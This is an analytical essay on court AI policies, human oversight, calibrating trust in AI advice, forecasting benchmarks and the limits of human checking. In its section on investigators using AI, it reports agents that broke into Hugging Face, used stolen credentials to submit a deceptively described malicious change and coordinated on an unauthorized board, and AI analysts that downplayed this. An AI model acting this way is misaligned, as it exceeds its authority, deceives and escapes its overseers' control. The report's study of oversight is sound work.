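Some courts have written their own AI policies without waiting for legislation. In July 2025, the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala issued one for the state's district courts. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reports that AI may not replace legal reasoning and that judges may never use it to reach findings, reliefs, orders or judgments. Findings include a court's conclusions about what happened, so the ban covers more than the final ruling.

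The Kerala policy allows AI as an assistive tool under human supervision, and India TV's *Kerala High Court bans AI use in judicial decisions* (2025) reports that it covers AI-powered legal research databases as well as chatbots. *Bench and Bot* (Jhalnia, 2025) notes that the policy binds district courts but not appellate courts. This gap is odd, because mistakes made on appeal have fewer chances of being corrected than mistakes made in district courts.

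The Judiciary of England and Wales issued new guidance to judges in October 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*. *Updated guidance on AI for judicial office holders*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that AI tools can help confirm what a judge already knows but are unreliable for deep research, analysis or finding new information. Another firm's summary, Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, reports that the guidance accepts AI for summarizing long texts and for administrative work but warns against using it for legal research.

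So these judges may let AI summarize but should be wary of letting it search. That makes sense if the aim is to limit AI to output that a judge can check. A judge who knows an area of law will probably recognize a false statement about it, and one who has a document can compare it with the summary. A judge who asks about an unfamiliar area has neither the knowledge nor the document needed to catch an invented case.

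UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) adds that judges must verify all AI output against primary sources and remain personally responsible for it. A judge who properly checks an AI summary of a long document has to read most of the document, which removes much of the benefit, while one who only spot-checks the summary may miss omissions. The warning about research may suit public chatbots better than specialized legal tools, since AI products beat lawyers on the research questions in Vals AI's 2025 study.

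The US federal judiciary's interim guidance, also from July 2025, is more permissive. Robert Conrad, director of the courts' administrative office, described it in an October 2025 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had asked about two judges who withdrew error-filled orders after their staff used AI. Conrad wrote that the guidance lets courts use and experiment with AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. It also recommends that users independently verify AI output and take extreme care with novel legal questions.

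The three policies agree that a judge should decide, but they differ on how far AI can help with research. Kerala's policy allows it under supervision, the American guidance relies on verification, and the English guidance discourages it. This disagreement is understandable because AI's usefulness for research depends on how good the tools are and how easily a judge can check them, while who should decide is mostly a question of legitimacy.

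### What judges say about using AI

There is little evidence on judges. Kieslich and colleagues summarize an interview study of German judges by Dhungel and Beute (2024). The judges welcomed the automation of routine tasks, such as issuing orders, but were more critical of using AI to calculate risk scores for people and cases. They seem to have separated routine steps from assessments of a particular person, much as the public is more willing to accept AI for tasks that don't call for personal treatment. The judges weren't simply limiting AI to research, since an order is formally a decision.

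Kieslich and colleagues also describe a survey of Portuguese judges, who saw risks in the lack of a human element and in AI support for drafting legal documents. A case study of Brazil's Supreme Court was more favorable, reporting that AI could speed up judgments and free people for more complex work. Views may differ between courts because saving time presumably matters more in those with large backlogs.

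*The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) reports that only 9% of US judges thought courts should use language models. That figure is weak evidence because it is second-hand and the paper gives the share of unsure judges as 68% in one place and 58% in another. The paper also cites a survey of more than 1,200 professionals in which 83% considered it inappropriate for AI to provide legal advice and 96% thought that letting it represent clients in court would go too far.

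All of these are statements about attitudes, and judges have an unusual reason to be careful about what they admit. The public disapproved when judges in the Netherlands used generative AI, as Kieslich and colleagues note, so a judge who uses a chatbot to look up a fact may prefer not to mention it. Records from courts' own AI systems would be better evidence of what judges delegate, although they would not include anything a judge typed into a personal account.

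### Whether a human decision is a real safeguard

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules of this kind can make matters worse. Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that the policies assume abilities most people don't have. Research suggests that people struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad and often make the combined decision less accurate. Yet the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

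A speaker in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the problem grows as systems improve, because people come to trust an accurate system and are then less likely to notice when it fails. But a more accurate system also makes fewer mistakes, so the total harm can fall even as the overseer gets worse at catching them.

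The best defense of the rules holds even if judges are bad at catching AI's errors. When a judge decides a case, a named person has to give reasons, and the losing side can attack those reasons on appeal. A court can discipline or remove a person, but punishing a model would mean nothing. Many people would also object to a machine deciding whether they lose their liberty or their children, even if it were accurate. Recital 61 of the AI Act reflects this, stating that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". EU data protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with legal effects made solely by a machine.

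This is a strong argument for having a judge decide, but it doesn't answer Green, because a judge can be accountable for a decision without being able to correct the system behind it. The argument also depends on how the judge reached the decision. If AI chose the precedents and the judge wrote honest reasons based on them, the losing side can challenge those reasons but may not know that the system passed over a better case. To contest the decision properly, they would need to know what the system searched for and what it returned. Their lawyer can repeat the search, which helps unless the lawyer's tool misses the same case.

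Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could review both. Article 14 could support a similar requirement, since it requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system. To test this, a court could insert known errors into a research tool's output and count how many its judges catch. But the article's wording doesn't require such a test, and a company may be able to comply with the article by providing training materials and an override button.

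### Calls for human control in November 2026

On November 30, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). Britain wants an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these four aims specifically addresses evidence that AI prepares for a human decision, although oversight and independent checks could be made to cover it.

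Earlier that month, the US and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, so it is unclear whether it covers the intelligence behind a decision. Requiring a human to be involved wouldn't settle that question, because a commander who approves a strike is involved even if an AI system picked the target and selected every image the commander saw.

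## Whether the distrust of AI judgment is well calibrated

Lawmakers can reserve a decision for a person even if a machine would decide better. A professional who ignores AI advice because it seems unreliable needs a different justification, because the AI may be more reliable than the professional. Whether the distrust is well calibrated depends on how often each is right and how well the professional can tell who is right when they disagree.

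### What a person adds to a machine's answer

Some decisions have one right answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumor. Suppose a person and a machine each answer the same cases alone, and the person then sees the machine's answers and makes the final decisions. The person's accuracy with advice is:

A = B + M·r + H·s

B is the share of cases that the human and the machine both get right alone, M the share that only the machine gets right, and H the share that only the human gets right. The human sides with the machine in a fraction *r* of the cases where only the machine is right, and keeps their own answer in a fraction *s* of the cases where only the human is right. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines these fractions and calls them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The formula assumes that people keep a right answer when the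 machine agrees with it, and never reach a right answer when they and the machine are both wrong.

Here is an invented example with 100 cases, in which *r* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.9:

| Who gets the case right alone | Cases | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the machine | 25 | 10 |
| Only the human | 8 | 7.2 |
| Neither | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 77.2 |

The human alone gets 68 cases right and the machine alone gets 85. Someone who always sided with whichever of them was right would get 93. With the machine's advice, the human gets 77.2, about nine more than without it but nearly eight fewer than the machine alone.

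To beat the machine, a person has to gain more cases by rejecting its wrong answers than they lose by rejecting its right ones. They gain 7.2 cases, so they must lose fewer than 7.2 of the 25 that only the machine gets right, which means *r* must exceed 0.712. To beat their own unaided score, they only need an *r* above 0.032. Advice can therefore help people a good deal without making them as accurate as the machine.

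The minimum *r* rises as the machine improves. Suppose a newer machine gets 95 cases right, while the person still gets 68 right and is the only one to be right in just two. Then *r* has to exceed 0.938, so the person would have to accept nearly all of the machine's good corrections to be worth including on accuracy alone.

Schemmer and colleagues measured *r* and *s* by asking 200 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. After each judgment, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could change their answer. When the verdict came without an explanation, *r* was 29.6% and *s* was 71.9%. The researchers took the high *s* as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, and the low *r* as a sign of severe under-reliance.

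I would read the numbers differently if the two figures are put side by side.

Participants had only two answers to choose from, so an *s* of 71.9% means that they switched to the AI's answer 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. They switched 29.6% of the time when it was right. They were reluctant to change their minds and could hardly tell good advice from bad. A high *s* alone is little evidence of good judgment, since someone who never changes their mind scores 100%.

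Their reluctance was also fairly sensible. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Participants who received no explanations got 55.5% right before they saw its advice. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, *r* rose to 38.9% while *s* stayed about the same, at 69.5%. The highlighting seems to have helped people see when the AI was right, but their results were still not statistically significantly better than when they worked alone.

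*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the problem of following a machine too often or too rarely overall from the problem of following it in the wrong cases. In the invented example, the person sides with the machine in 10.8 of the 33 cases where only one of them is right. Someone who sided with it equally often, but only when it was right, would score 78.8, just 1.6 points more than this person. Gaining the remaining 14.2 points, up to 93, would require following the machine more often, so this person's main problem is distrust.

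Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People followed the advice slightly too often, but this hurt their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more, so a warning to trust AI less would hardly have helped. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that explanations have rarely brought the expected benefits either.

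### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

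| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Together, against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |

The first two rows show the same pattern as the invented example, in which people did better with the AI's advice than without it, but worse than the AI alone. The last two rows matter most for calibration. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the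 AI, which would mean that human judgment adds least where the AI is strongest.

Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the person or the AI working alone is a demanding test, because an organization may not know in advance which of them will do better. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and the AI systems tested are old. With better AI, there would probably be more tasks where the AI does better alone than with a person, unless people also learn to use its advice better.

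The gain for creating content wasn't statistically different from zero, but it differed significantly from the loss for decisions. A person and an AI writing a document can each add something the other missed, which isn't possible when they must choose between two answers and only one is right. The doctors who wrote treatment plans with GPT-5.4 were creating content, and they added actions the model had missed.

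These experiments provide little evidence about letting AI find information and leaving the judgment to people. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI different parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

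### What distrust follows besides accuracy

Well-calibrated distrust of AI would be lower for tasks that AI does better. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the meta-analysis that MIT Sloan describes, suggests that people's distrust is partly calibrated, since they prefer AI when it seems more capable than a person and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. Jackson Lu, a co-author quoted in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, says people prefer the human if either condition isn't met.

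The first condition concerns perceived capability. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study's setting, so the result can't show whether the people who rejected AI were right about it. Someone can follow this rule and still be badly calibrated if their view of AI is two years old. The second condition has less to do with accuracy, since a patient may want a doctor to choose the treatment even while believing a machine would choose better.

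In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Lehmann and Bos found that consumers trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two online field studies with over 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the same researchers explain that people often assume algorithms are bad at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion. But when the researchers made a task seem more objective, people trusted algorithms more for that task.

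If people trust an algorithm more when its task is described differently, that counts against the view that distrust tracks accuracy, because a new description doesn't improve the algorithm. The description might still tell people something relevant, such as that the task has measurable results to learn from. But professionals could also be mistakenly letting a description affect their trust when they call their own work "judgment". Reading a scan for cancer feels like using trained intuition, but it also has a right answer that a biopsy can reveal.

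Some of the aversion may disappear once people see the actual answers. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had participants evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants didn't systematically favor the human answers. Antoniou also distinguishes a belief that algorithms are less able from a plain dislike of choosing them. Evidence about accuracy can correct the belief but doesn't affect the dislike.

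### Forecasting as a test of judgment

Most professional judgments are hard to score. Forecasts are an exception, because they can be checked against what happens, and nobody can look up the answer in advance. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions, and found that the experts did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group who did much better, known as superforecasters. Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that such predictions also test AI systems, which, like experts, are good at justifying themselves plausibly.

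ForecastBench is a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. It rates forecasters on an index where someone who gives every event a 50% chance scores 50, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 100. Harford reports that superforecasters typically score 68.9, the best specialized AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general language models with no special tuning just over 61. Even the best are far from perfect, since a forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

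The benchmark's two kinds of question roughly match the division between finding and judging. Dataset questions concern series such as share prices, where it helps to look up a lot of data and work out how often something usually happens. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often call for judgment about a one-off event. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. If this comparison is sound, AI caught up on the harder kind of judgment about two months after the easier kind.

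Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it benefits if they stay ahead, but some of its objections are sound. The human scores come from 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, though they normally do better in teams. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of newer questions but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Some questions taken from markets, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could also have come from a dataset.

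Good Judgment's most interesting objection is that an AI system may copy other people's forecasts. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that repeats a market price is reporting the judgment of thousands of traders rather than making its own, much as a medical chatbot can repeat a committee's guideline. Copying may be useful, but it wouldn't help with a question that no market has priced.

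Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human scores by having a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of the best bots against that team. Zero would mean that they did equally well:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
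|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals still have some advantage individually, because four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine of the ten in spring. According to the Metaculus analysis of the spring tournament, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

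Distrust of AI forecasting was justified in mid-2025, but the reason for it then no longer holds. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought the best models were close to the best humans on social and political questions, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company.

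Professional decisions usually need conditional forecasts, which these tournaments don't test. A doctor, for example, wants to know what will happen to a patient on each of two drugs. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the things researchers still have to test. They are hard to score because the patient takes only one of the drugs. Even with accurate forecasts for both, the doctor would still have to weigh the risk of bleeding against the risk of stroke.

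The forecasting evidence is therefore a reason not to distrust AI judgment as a whole category, but it doesn't show that AI judges well everywhere. Models can prove major theorems, yet they did little better than chance at predicting which research proposals an expert would prefer. Trusting AI to find information is no safer as a general rule. AI products have outscored lawyers on legal research, while other lawyers were submitting court filings that cited cases AI had invented.

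### Depending on reasons one doesn't hold

Professionals sometimes also defend their distrust by saying that they can't see the reasons behind a machine's judgment, so they feel they have no right to act on it. Philosophers have long debated a version of this problem that involves only people.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something without holding the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a large trial hasn't examined the patients in it, and probably couldn't reproduce the statistics. Hardwig thinks people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who depended on experts.

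This suggests a case for selective trust. When an AI system finds a trial, the doctor can check the reasons for believing its result by reading the researchers' paper or writing to them. When the system recommends a drug, there may be no person who knows the reasons for the recommendation. The doctor would have to trust the system's own reasoning, and its explanation may not describe how it produced the answer.

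The argument is weaker than it looks. Hardwig requires only that the person have good grounds for thinking the reasons exist, not the ability to inspect them. People also trust a thermometer because it has been right before, without supposing that it has reasons. If an AI system's recommendations had a long record of turning out well, that record could support relying on them in the same way.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. The layperson can compare the experts' arguments, credentials, interests, biases and track records, and see how many other experts agree with each. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day.

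Several of these tests are much less useful for choosing between a doctor's opinion and a chatbot's. Language models produce persuasive arguments for right and wrong answers alike, which is why explanations led people to accept so many errors in Irons and colleagues' experiment. Agreement is also weaker evidence. Goldman pointed out that a hundred followers who repeat whatever their guru says add nothing to the guru's opinion, and three chatbots trained on much of the same text may be more like those followers than like three independent experts. Track records remain the most useful test, but they exist mainly for tasks with quick, visible outcomes.

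### Three grounds for distrust

Most of the reasons doctors, lawyers and scientists give for not leaving judgment to AI fall into three groups. AI may be less accurate than they are, its answers may take too much effort to check, or a person may have to be accountable for the result. Better models affect each of these differently.

Lower accuracy is a good reason to distrust AI on a given task until the AI improves at it. That reason should last longest where the person knows something the AI doesn't, which keeps H large in the formula. But people are poor judges of their own advantage. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which uses the same measures of reliance as Schemmer and colleagues, examines how an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately.

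The difficulty of checking AI judgments remains a partial reason for distrust as models become more accurate. If a check takes ten minutes and always exposes an error, a person checking answers that are wrong 15% of the time finds an error about every 67 minutes on average. When only 1% of the answers are wrong, it takes nearly 17 hours. At some point it makes more sense to check a sample and rely on the track record than to check every answer. But someone has to be able to check that sample, and in fields where outcomes take years or never become clear, a model can become more accurate than the professionals without their having good grounds to believe that it has. Their distrust would then be reasonable given the evidence they have, but it would still lead to worse decisions.

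Greater accuracy doesn't weaken the objection about responsibility, because a more accurate model is no easier to hold to account. Responsibility can also require more than accuracy. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that experts shouldn't assert what they know only second-hand, since people hold them to a higher standard. On that view, a doctor shouldn't pass on a chatbot's conclusion as a medical opinion, however reliable the chatbot is. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reject the argument because scientists divide up their work and can't avoid asserting things they know only from others. Doctors do the same whenever they repeat a specialist's advice.

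Making a decision oneself can also have value beyond accuracy. Harford compares asking AI for a forecast to asking it for an essay, because in both cases the person misses the experience of thinking the matter through. Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization, a benefit people wouldn't get from reading an AI forecast.

These reasons justify leaving the decision to a person, but not rejecting good advice. A doctor who is responsible for a patient's treatment has, if anything, a stronger duty to use the most accurate advice available. In the invented example, the person could stay in charge and match the machine by raising *r* from 0.4 to 0.712, provided they kept rejecting nine in ten of its wrong answers. The experiments suggest that continuing to reject wrong answers is the difficult part, because people who start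 accepting more advice tend to accept more bad advice too.

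## What the human overseer still has to check

A doctor who asks an AI system only for the relevant trials, and then decides for herself, has no recommendation to reject. The AI can still lead her to the wrong decision if its search leaves out a trial that would have changed her mind, so making the decision herself doesn't guarantee that she controls it.

### Why choosing the sources is already a judgment

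Thousands of papers mention the drugs that a patient with an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys could take. Her doctor can read perhaps a dozen, so someone or something has to choose them. Whether a trial applies to her is a medical question. One trial may have excluded people with kidneys as weak as hers, while another included them but tested an outdated dose. A system that returns only one of these trials has in effect judged whether it matters more to match her kidney function or to test a current dose.

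A doctor who uses AI to find trials weighs the ones it returns. Two equally good doctors could prescribe different drugs because their tools returned different trials, and both would sincerely say they had decided for themselves.

Librarians, journal editors and junior colleagues also choose what a doctor reads, so this problem isn't unique to AI. If 19 trials agree, leaving out a twentieth that agrees with them doesn't change the conclusion. A search can do harm if it misses trials that differ from the rest, for instance because the researchers who found a side effect called it by an unusual name.

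Experts can use their own knowledge to catch omissions when the missing item is well known and they have time to look for it. A cardiologist knows the major trials of blood thinners and would notice if one were absent, and a doctor with doubts can search again. This safeguard is much weaker when a doctor asks about something outside her specialty, or about trials published since she last read up on the subject, which is when she most needs a search tool.

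Experts may not notice gaps even in their own field. In *Modular literature review*, reviewers checked a large review of health research by running 29 extra searches, and found four records they had probably missed. They also asked an international panel of experts whether anything was missing. Most said no, and the others suggested only studies already in the review. The panel may have seen a version that included the four records, so their answers don't clearly show that experts would have overlooked them.

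A machine's selection can also mislead people who have all the evidence. Some software marks suspicious spots on mammograms, which are X-rays used to look for breast cancer. According to *The message matters*, when the software fails to mark a cancer, people miss it more often than they would without the software. The marks draw their attention elsewhere, even though the cancer is still on the screen. When a search leaves out a trial, the person checking the results doesn't see that trial at all.

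### Estimating how much a search missed

Suppose 20 court decisions are relevant to a client's case, and an AI search finds 18 of them. By checking those 18, a lawyer may discover that the AI misquoted a decision or included an irrelevant one. But she won't learn whether the AI missed any relevant decisions, or how many.

Suppose a law librarian searches the same collection without seeing the AI's results. He finds ten relevant decisions, nine of which the AI also found.

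| | Librarian found | Librarian missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI found | 9 | 9 |
| AI missed | 1 | 1 (estimated) |

The AI found 18 decisions, including nine of the librarian's ten. If those ten are typical of all the relevant decisions, the AI found about nine-tenths of the total, so the total is about 20 (18 × 10 / 9). The two searches together found 19, so about one decision is still missing. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and checking what share of a later catch is marked.

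The calculation depends on the two searches being independent, as *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) shows when deriving it. Independence means the librarian's search is just as likely to find a decision the AI missed as one the AI found.

Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply the method to literature reviews and correct it for small numbers. Their formula raises the estimate of decisions that both searches missed from one to about 2.2, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so the lawyer should allow for anything from none to about five. The estimate is more useful for larger searches. In a medical review that Webster and Kemp describe, one author found 177 relevant papers and another found 265, with 171 in common. Together they found 271, and the formula suggests that they missed about four.

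The method also assumes that every item is equally easy to find. Suppose ten more decisions are relevant to the client's case, but they all use an old legal term that neither the AI nor the librarian searched for. The numbers in the table and the estimate of 20 stay the same, although the true total is now 30. Webster and Kemp therefore suggest treating the estimate as a lower bound when some items are harder to find than others.

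### Why a similar model makes a poor second searcher

A lawyer without a librarian might ask another AI model to do the second search. If that model was trained on much the same text, it will probably try the same search terms and miss the same oddly worded decisions. Suppose it also finds ten decisions, all of which the first model had already found. The simple estimate becomes 18 × 10 / 10 = 18, so nothing appears to be missing, although two decisions are.

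*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on large sets of test questions and found that different models often chose the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct relationship between them. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. So as models improve, a second model used as a check will probably miss fewer errors, but it may also become less independent of the first.

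*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models tested got the same six of 46 science questions wrong. The sample is small, but the models were often confident when they shared a wrong answer, so an overseer could not have relied on low confidence to spot these errors.

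These studies tested answers to multiple-choice questions, not searches, so they are only indirect evidence that models overlook the same documents. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but a vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. Combining searches avoids this loss, because a lawyer can keep every relevant decision that either model finds. A second AI search is therefore still worth running to find more decisions, but close agreement between the two searches is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

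Searching by a different route helps more. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* looked at 302 citations in published medical reviews, 46 of which a search of two major databases would have missed. Of those 46, 24 appeared in the reference lists of papers that the search found. A reference list reflects what another researcher thought was relevant, so it can lead to a paper whose wording doesn't match the search terms. The other 22 would still have been missed, and 12 of those were abstracts that the two databases didn't contain.

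### Investigators who needed AI to do the reading

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Three outside investigators then had six days at OpenAI to work out what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti (2026) estimates in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the transcripts alone were as long as roughly 10,000 novels.

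In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents analyzed the material and picked out a small number of excerpts for the investigators to read. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to follow and often had to take on trust. While preparing one early chart, an agent missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

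A second AI opinion didn't always help. One of OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code on Hugging Face, with a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another AI analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the account might be too harsh, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the unauthorized message board the agents were using to coordinate the attack.

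The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found no sign that the analysts had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

The investigators checked whether their collection of transcripts was complete by trying to trace a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a sensible check on the data, but it couldn't show whether the AI analysts had picked the right excerpts. METR also points out that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, so the investigators would have learned much less without it.

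### Fewer errors, but harder ones to catch

Better models make fewer mistakes, but they also produce more output for each person to review, and reviewers become more likely to miss the remaining errors.

The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 old mammograms into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the 14 radiologists were also reading their usual cases, so only about 1% of everything they read during the study showed cancer. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read only those 100 mammograms, in one sitting, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed the first time.

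The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but in the clinic the radiologists thought they were looking at real patients, so if anything they should have been more careful there.

If those rates carried over to reviewing AI answers, a reviewer would miss an average of 1.2 errors in a set of 20 answers with ten wrong, and three errors in a set of 1,000 answers with ten wrong. Any single answer in the larger set would be much safer to rely on, because only 0.3% of the answers would be undetected errors instead of 6%. But the reviewer would catch a smaller share of the errors, 70% instead of 88%.

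Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 results from 29 publications on searches for rare targets. People could tell targets from other things about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but they required much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Professionals showed no less of this bias than novices. Small studies reported the largest effects, so the true average effect may be smaller.

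The bias was stronger when people learned after each case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A reviewer who keeps hearing that the AI was right may be in a similar position.

Other research suggests that the problem extends beyond images. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed fewer of an automated system's failures when it was more reliable. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions might help. But participants in these experiments weren't looking for false sentences in well-written summaries, which takes reading and knowledge as well as attention.

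The errors that remain may also be inherently harder to catch, like the misdescribed court decisions that source-grounded tools still produce. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. They also caught 51% of false positives and 40% of false negatives, which fits the idea that an AI system's omissions are harder to notice.

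### Whether the skill to check fades

Experts can bring their own knowledge to oversight only if they keep it, and a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland suggested that they may not. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centers did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

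The doctors may have come to depend on the marks and looked less carefully without them. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random. Once AI was available, doctors may have used it for some kinds of patients more than others, which would change the mix of patients examined without it. The season or other changes at the centers could also have affected the results.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

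| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This isn't a direct replication of the Polish study, which measured unassisted work while the doctors were still using AI for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring, but hospitals are unlikely to remove the AI, so the situation in the Polish study is more common.

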